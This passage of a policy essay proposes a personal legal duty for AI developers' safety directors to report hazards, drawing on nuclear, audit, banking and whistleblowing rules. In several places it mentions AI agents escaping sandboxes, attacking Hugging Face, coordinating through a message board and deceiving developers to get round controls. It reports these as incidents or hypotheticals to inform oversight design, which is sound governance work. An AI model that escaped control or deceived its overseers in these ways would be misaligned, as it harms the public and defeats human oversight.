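Directors who left quietly may still have been dissatisfied with their companies' safety. At Fuqi, five directors and executives reportedly left for "personal reasons" in the same two years that Brody and Hollander resigned in protest. OpenAI said Musk left in 2018 to avoid a future conflict with Tesla's work on AI, but both sides later described a serious dispute over who would control OpenAI and how to run it.

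Nor is every quiet departure a hidden protest. Christiano had an obvious reason to leave Anthropic's trust, and nothing public suggests that he had quarrelled with the company. He has also tried to stop people from reading too much into his seat at OpenAI. When he joined, he published numerical estimates of the risk and a list of what developers could do to reduce it, including sharing evidence of how well their safeguards work. Few directors give outsiders anything like this to compare with their departure. If he leaves, he could publish new estimates and say how much of the list OpenAI had done.

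The rule for departing auditors is better than the one for departing directors. When a listed company changes its auditor, it must report the change and ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account. The auditor can still be evasive, but if it won't write a letter, the company should disclose that too, according to the SEC's guidance.

Anthropic and OpenAI could do the same for all their safety directors without waiting for a change in the law. Each could ask anyone leaving the trust, the SSC or a board safety committee whether a disagreement about safety had contributed to the decision, and publish the answer or the refusal to answer. The company would have to promise not to sue over an honest answer, and the director could leave out dangerous technical details. Some people would still deny any disagreement. But a director who wanted to leave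 quietly over a failed bioweapons test would have to refuse to answer or lie in writing, and some would probably find it easier to tell the truth.

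## Laws that require hazards to be reported

A director who resigns over the failed bioweapons test may warn a regulator, but usually no law requires it. Whistleblower laws protect some of the people who choose to report a danger. In a few industries, the law requires people to report dangers.

The law can place the duty to report on the company or on each director. If the duty falls on the company, managers usually decide whether an event must be reported and how to describe it, and the company pays any fine. If it falls on each director, a director must report even when the rest of the board votes against it. A director accused of disloyalty for reporting can also point out that a legal requirement to disclose normally overrides a duty of confidentiality.

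### Directors of nuclear companies

Section 206 of the US Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 puts the obligation on individuals. It covers each director and "responsible officer", such as the president, of companies that build, own or run nuclear facilities or supply their safety-related parts. The detailed rules, known as Part 21, are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*:

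1. When a company finds a faulty part or a breach of the safety rules, it has 60 days to work out whether the problem could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a major loss of protection for the public. If it needs longer, it must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an interim report.
2. If the problem could create such a hazard, the company must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days.
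3. That person must notify the NRC within two days, and in writing within 30.

Directors must also report if they learn of the hazard some other way. They may ask someone else to make the report but remain responsible for it, and they need not report a hazard if they know someone has already told the NRC about it in writing. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Compliance with safety regulations*, anyone who "knowingly and consciously" fails to report faces a fine. Wilful violations of the NRC's rules can also be crimes. A director who honestly misjudges a defect faces little risk of punishment.

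The timetable would be much too slow for an AI launch. A company that used every day allowed could take more than two months to tell the NRC. By then, the model that failed its test would have been on sale for about two months. The 60 days start only when the company finishes the document that first identifies the problem, so slow paperwork delays the report further.

### Defects that nuclear plants did not report

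A second set of rules requires operating plants to report events such as the actual loss of a safety function. Part 21 is stricter because it covers defects that *could* cause such a loss. For example, if one of a plant's several water pumps fails because of a design flaw and the others keep working, the failure doesn't count as an event under the second set of rules, but other plants with the same pump need to know about it.

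In 1991 the NRC tried to reduce duplicate paperwork by letting plants meet their Part 21 duties through event reports. Some companies concluded that if a defect had not caused a reportable event, they did not have to report it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011) found that companies running at least 28% of US reactors followed this reading as standard practice. Over ten months, NRC staff had found 24 event reports that pointed to defects the plants had not reported under Part 21. The NRC had not fined a plant for such a lapse in at least eight years.

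The problem was slow to fix. Almost five years later, *Status of Recommendations* (Uhle, 2016) updated the inspector general on recommendations that were still unfinished. Suppliers were also confused about how to apply Part 21 because the guidance was unclear or contradictory, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Vendor Inspection Program*.

The NRC has kept the personal duty and in March 2026 extended it to a new category of reactors. Other details may have changed since, because a presidential order gave the NRC until November 2026 to rewrite all its regulations. The auditors studied plants rather than the individual directors whom the statute names, so there is little evidence of how the duty affects a director's behaviour.

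### The auditor's ladder

Accountants who audit listed companies have a duty that takes effect only when the company fails to act. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, as set out in the U.S. Code, it has four steps:

1. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act tells the managers and makes sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is trivial.
2. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, nobody fixes it, and the auditor expects to resign or depart from its standard report as a result, the auditor reports to the board.
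3. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. The auditor may resign at this point, but must still report.

Unlike a safety director, an auditor therefore can't avoid the duty by leaving quietly. Private parties can't sue the auditor over the report's contents, and the SEC can fine an auditor who wilfully withholds the report.

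Few cases reach the SEC, which has received about five reports a year over 29 years, according to its *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission “Rule 10A-1”*. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 29 reports by May 2003 in its *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), although that period included the Enron and WorldCom frauds. The SEC had taken action against eight of the companies, was investigating ten more, and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action.

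The accounting profession explained the numbers by saying that managers and boards usually fix the problem once an auditor raises it. The SEC also believes that the duty gives auditors more leverage. John Dingell, the congressman who had requested the count, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats.

Both sides could be partly right. If the threat of a report leads a company to fix the problem, no report is filed, so a low count can't show that the escalation ladder has failed. But by the same date the SEC had also brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report. That is one alleged failure for every four reports, counting only the failures the SEC caught.

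Section 10A would not cover the failed bioweapons test, because it applies only to illegal acts that affect the accounts. But its procedure would suit a safety committee well, because the company gets a short, fixed time to report the problem itself and the outsider must act if it doesn't.

### Bank risk committees

American bank rules concentrate on getting bad news to the board. *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023) requires bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets to have a risk committee. The committee must meet at least quarterly, keep full records, receive regular reports from the chief risk officer and include someone with experience of managing risk. A parallel rule in the Code for somewhat smaller banks makes the chief risk officer responsible for reporting weaknesses and emerging risks to the committee.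 The officer answers to the committee as well as the chief executive, and the bank must not pay the officer in a way that discourages an objective view of its risks.

The committee itself has no duty to warn the regulator. But bank examiners can read its records, and regulators can penalise a bank that breaks the rules or order it to improve.

This arrangement broke down at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had no chief risk officer for about a year while it was growing quickly, The Independent reported, and its executives' pay included no incentives for managing risk. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and California's bank regulator finished reviewing the board's effectiveness in May 2022, ten months before the bank collapsed. After the collapse, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that the board had failed to oversee the bank's leaders and that the Fed's own supervisors had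 not acted forcefully enough.

One failure doesn't show that risk committees are useless, since banks that avoid trouble aren't reviewed in this way. The SSC would gain a lot from an equivalent of the chief risk officer, someone inside OpenAI whose job includes telling the committee what has gone wrong.

### Britain's whistleblowers' champions

Since 2016 large British banks and insurers have had to name a "whistleblowers' champion", normally a non-executive director. The champion oversees the firm's system for handling staff concerns, including how it protects people who speak up, and ensures the board gets a report on it at least once a year. The firm must also tell the Financial Conduct Authority if it loses an employment tribunal case brought by a whistleblower. The regulators can fine a firm that neglects these duties. They can sometimes fine the champion too, because the champion normally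 holds a post that they approve.

The champion looks after the system and does not have to report each hazard. The champion rule did not stop Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, from trying in mid-2016 to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit. Firms had been required to appoint their champions only a few months earlier. Another employee later raised the matter, and it reached the board. The regulators fined Staley about £640,000 in 2018, but he kept his job.

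An AI developer could cheaply copy the champion role. If Narasimhan were Anthropic's champion, for example, a researcher who distrusted the managers would know which director to contact.

### What AI developers must report now

AI developers already have several reporting duties, all of which fall on organisations:

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
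| California's SB 53 | The developer | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | A serious safety incident | 72 hours | New York State |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The developer | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |
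| California memorandum, paragraph 17 | OpenAI's PBC | Nothing specific | At least once a year | The public |
| Paragraph 18 | Members of a Foundation committee, and senior members of the PBC | Nothing specific | Meetings twice a year and quarterly | California's attorney general |
| Paragraph 19 | The Foundation | A change of control, mission, Class N rights or headquarters | 21 days in advance | California's attorney general |

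SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

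The failed bioweapons test fits none of these categories, because the developer ran the test deliberately and nobody was hurt. The state might learn of it from the summary of risk assessments that a large developer must publish with a new model, but by then the launch would be under way. The break-in at Hugging Face comes closer, but it caused no known injury, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes. Outsiders can't easily check what a developer reported, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests.

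The EU's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to health or property, and severe disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and the Hugging Face attack should fit that category more easily. Signatories also promise to send the AI Office a report on each new model's risks around the time of its release. That report should include the failed test, as described by the developer.

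SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither law makes directors pay a penalty when their company fails to report.

Paragraphs 17 to 20 of the memorandum fill few of these gaps, because no safety incident triggers any of them. Paragraph 18 lets the California Attorney General meet members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee, but doesn't mention the SSC, whose members would know most about a failed test. The paragraph also promises the state "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. Not For Private Gain found nothing public about how often these meetings happen or what they cover. The state later complained about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas, which suggests that it had not learned what it wanted to know from the meetings.

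Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the corporate changes listed in paragraph 19. A reporting law could usefully copy the rule that a notice missing required information does not count as filed, which prevents OpenAI from starting the 21 days with a vague letter.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent proposals would also leave the duty with the company. In June 2025 a group of experts convened by California's governor recommended a system for reporting AI incidents, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became an Anthropic trustee, was one of the group's three leaders. The following month, Anthropic proposed transparency rules that would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results, and would make it illegal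 for them to lie about following their frameworks.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme and provide information about them on request. A developer that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The disclosures about the SSC that Not For Private Gain requested in September 2026 would also come from the company, months after the events.

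The closest recent American attempt to impose personal responsibility was SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance. It would not have required an outside director to report a danger.

There are good reasons to place the reporting duty on the company first, since it has the evidence and can afford lawyers and engineers to assess it. A personal duty to report would be a backup for cases in which the company does not.

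### A draft duty for safety directors

A workable duty could combine the personal responsibility in the nuclear rule with the auditor's escalation steps. It would cover a developer's directors, the members of any committee or trust that oversees its safety, and board observers with a safety role. A law that copied the nuclear definition of a director, someone authorised to manage and direct an organisation's affairs, might not cover Anthropic's trustees, or Kolter as an observer at the PBC.

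The duty would begin when one of these people gets information reasonably indicating that:

- a model already released, or due for release within 30 days, has failed a test for catastrophic harm, and nobody has shown that the fix works;
- a model has escaped the developer's control; or
- someone has hidden either of these from the directors.

The director would then follow these steps:

1. Within 24 hours, tell the company in writing.
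2. Give the company 48 hours to report to the state, or to show why there is nothing to report.
3. If the company does neither, or its explanation doesn't remove the concern, report to the state within another 24 hours.

A director who suspects concealment, or who thinks lives are in immediate danger, would report directly to the state within 24 hours. California's Office of Emergency Services, which already receives SB 53 reports, could receive these too. SSC members would also send theirs to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The report would be confidential and would omit the prompts that produced the dangerous answers. The director would be immune from private lawsuits over the report and would pay a fine only for knowingly failing to make one. Resigning would not end the duty to report.

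If the committee heard about the failed test at noon on Monday, the state would receive a report by noon on Friday, three days before the launch. SB 53 doesn't let the state block a release, and the report would achieve more if a legislature added that power. Even without it, managers might hesitate to launch a model that the state had already been warned about in writing.

### A false alarm

A false alarm may take only an email and a day of testing to resolve. Suppose Narasimhan sends his written notice on Tuesday. On Wednesday the testers discover they tested an early version of the model, without the safeguards it will have at launch. They repeat the test on the right version, which passes. The company sends him both results, and he has nothing to report.

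If the testers found their mistake only the following week, he would already have reported and would send a correction. That would waste some of the state's time and embarrass him a little. Confidentiality would prevent most of the other damage, since investors would not see the mistaken warning.

### An ambiguous test result

Suppose that novices who used the model did slightly better at planning a biological weapon than novices who used a search engine, but the difference could be due to chance. One outside biologist, Narasimhan, thinks the result is worrying, and another, Liddell, thinks it is noise.

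"Reasonably indicating" is a low standard, so Narasimhan should report. Liddell would probably not be fined for staying silent, because he honestly saw no failure. The draft would therefore treat the two directors differently even though they had the same papers. That seems unavoidable in any duty based on what a person knows.

A rule modeled on the nuclear interim report would help. The company could study an unclear result for as long as it liked while the model stayed unreleased. If the result was still unclear the day before launch, every director who knew of it would have to report it, whatever they expected the study to find. Managers who wanted to avoid a report would then have a reason to finish the study before launch.

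### A concealed incident

In the third case, a researcher tells Kolter that agents escaped from their sandbox three weeks ago and that a manager removed the incident from the committee's papers. Kolter would report to the state within 24 hours without warning the company first, which would stop the manager from tampering with the evidence. He wouldn't need to win a vote on the SSC or prove who had removed what from the papers.

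But if the researcher says nothing, Kolter has no information and so no duty. Concealment may also be less common than misunderstanding, as with the message board that OpenAI's agents used before the Hugging Face attack. A personal duty would have achieved nothing at that stage unless the company also had to report such events to a director. The nuclear rule requires this within five days, but one day would be better for AI developers.

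### Whether directors would report too much

A director who can be fined for failing to report a hazard, but faces no penalty for reporting needlessly, may report everything. US law, for example, punishes banks for failing to report suspicious transactions, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could read closely.

Nuclear companies and auditors have instead reported too little, probably because their thresholds are higher and regulators have seldom punished them for it. The draft is closer to their rules than to the banks', since it covers only a few kinds of serious event and penalises only knowing failures to report. Loss of control would be the hardest kind to handle, because OpenAI reportedly admitted to more than 80 such cases in testing. The state could accept a weekly list of minor escapes and require an urgent report only when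 agents reached a system outside the company or the developer could not stop them.

### Whether managers would hide bad news

If telling a director about a hazard starts a legal deadline, managers have a reason to tell directors less. They might call a failed test "preliminary" until after the launch, much as a nuclear company can postpone its 60-day deadline by not finishing a document. This is a more serious problem than over-reporting, because safety directors depend on managers for most of what they know. A duty that left directors less informed could do more harm than good.

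Giving managers the same duty would partly solve this problem. Section 206 covers responsible officers as well as directors, so a nuclear executive who keeps a defect from the board still has to report it. If the AI duty covered the chief executive and the head of safety, hiding a failed test from Narasimhan would not protect them, and they could be fined if a researcher later spoke up. Managers could still avoid learning the details, so the law would also need to protect researchers who know about the failed test and let them contact directors freely.

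### Whether anyone would still take the seat

A personal duty to report would put off some candidates, especially those with other careers to protect. Nuclear companies have had to find directors under section 206 for about half a century. Accounting firms still audit listed companies even though the SEC has barred auditors from practising before it, in some cases for years, for failing to report. Neither example shows how many good people declined. The pool of AI experts is also much smaller than the pool of people who could sit on a power company's board.

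A legal duty to report might make the seat easier for other candidates to accept. A professor who has to tell friends at the developer that their launch is unsafe could truthfully say that the law requires a report within a few days. The friends might still be angry, but they could not reasonably ask the professor to break the law. Insurance should also be manageable, because the company could pay for a lawyer to advise each director during those days for much less than it would cost to defend a lawsuit over a warning that nobody passed on.
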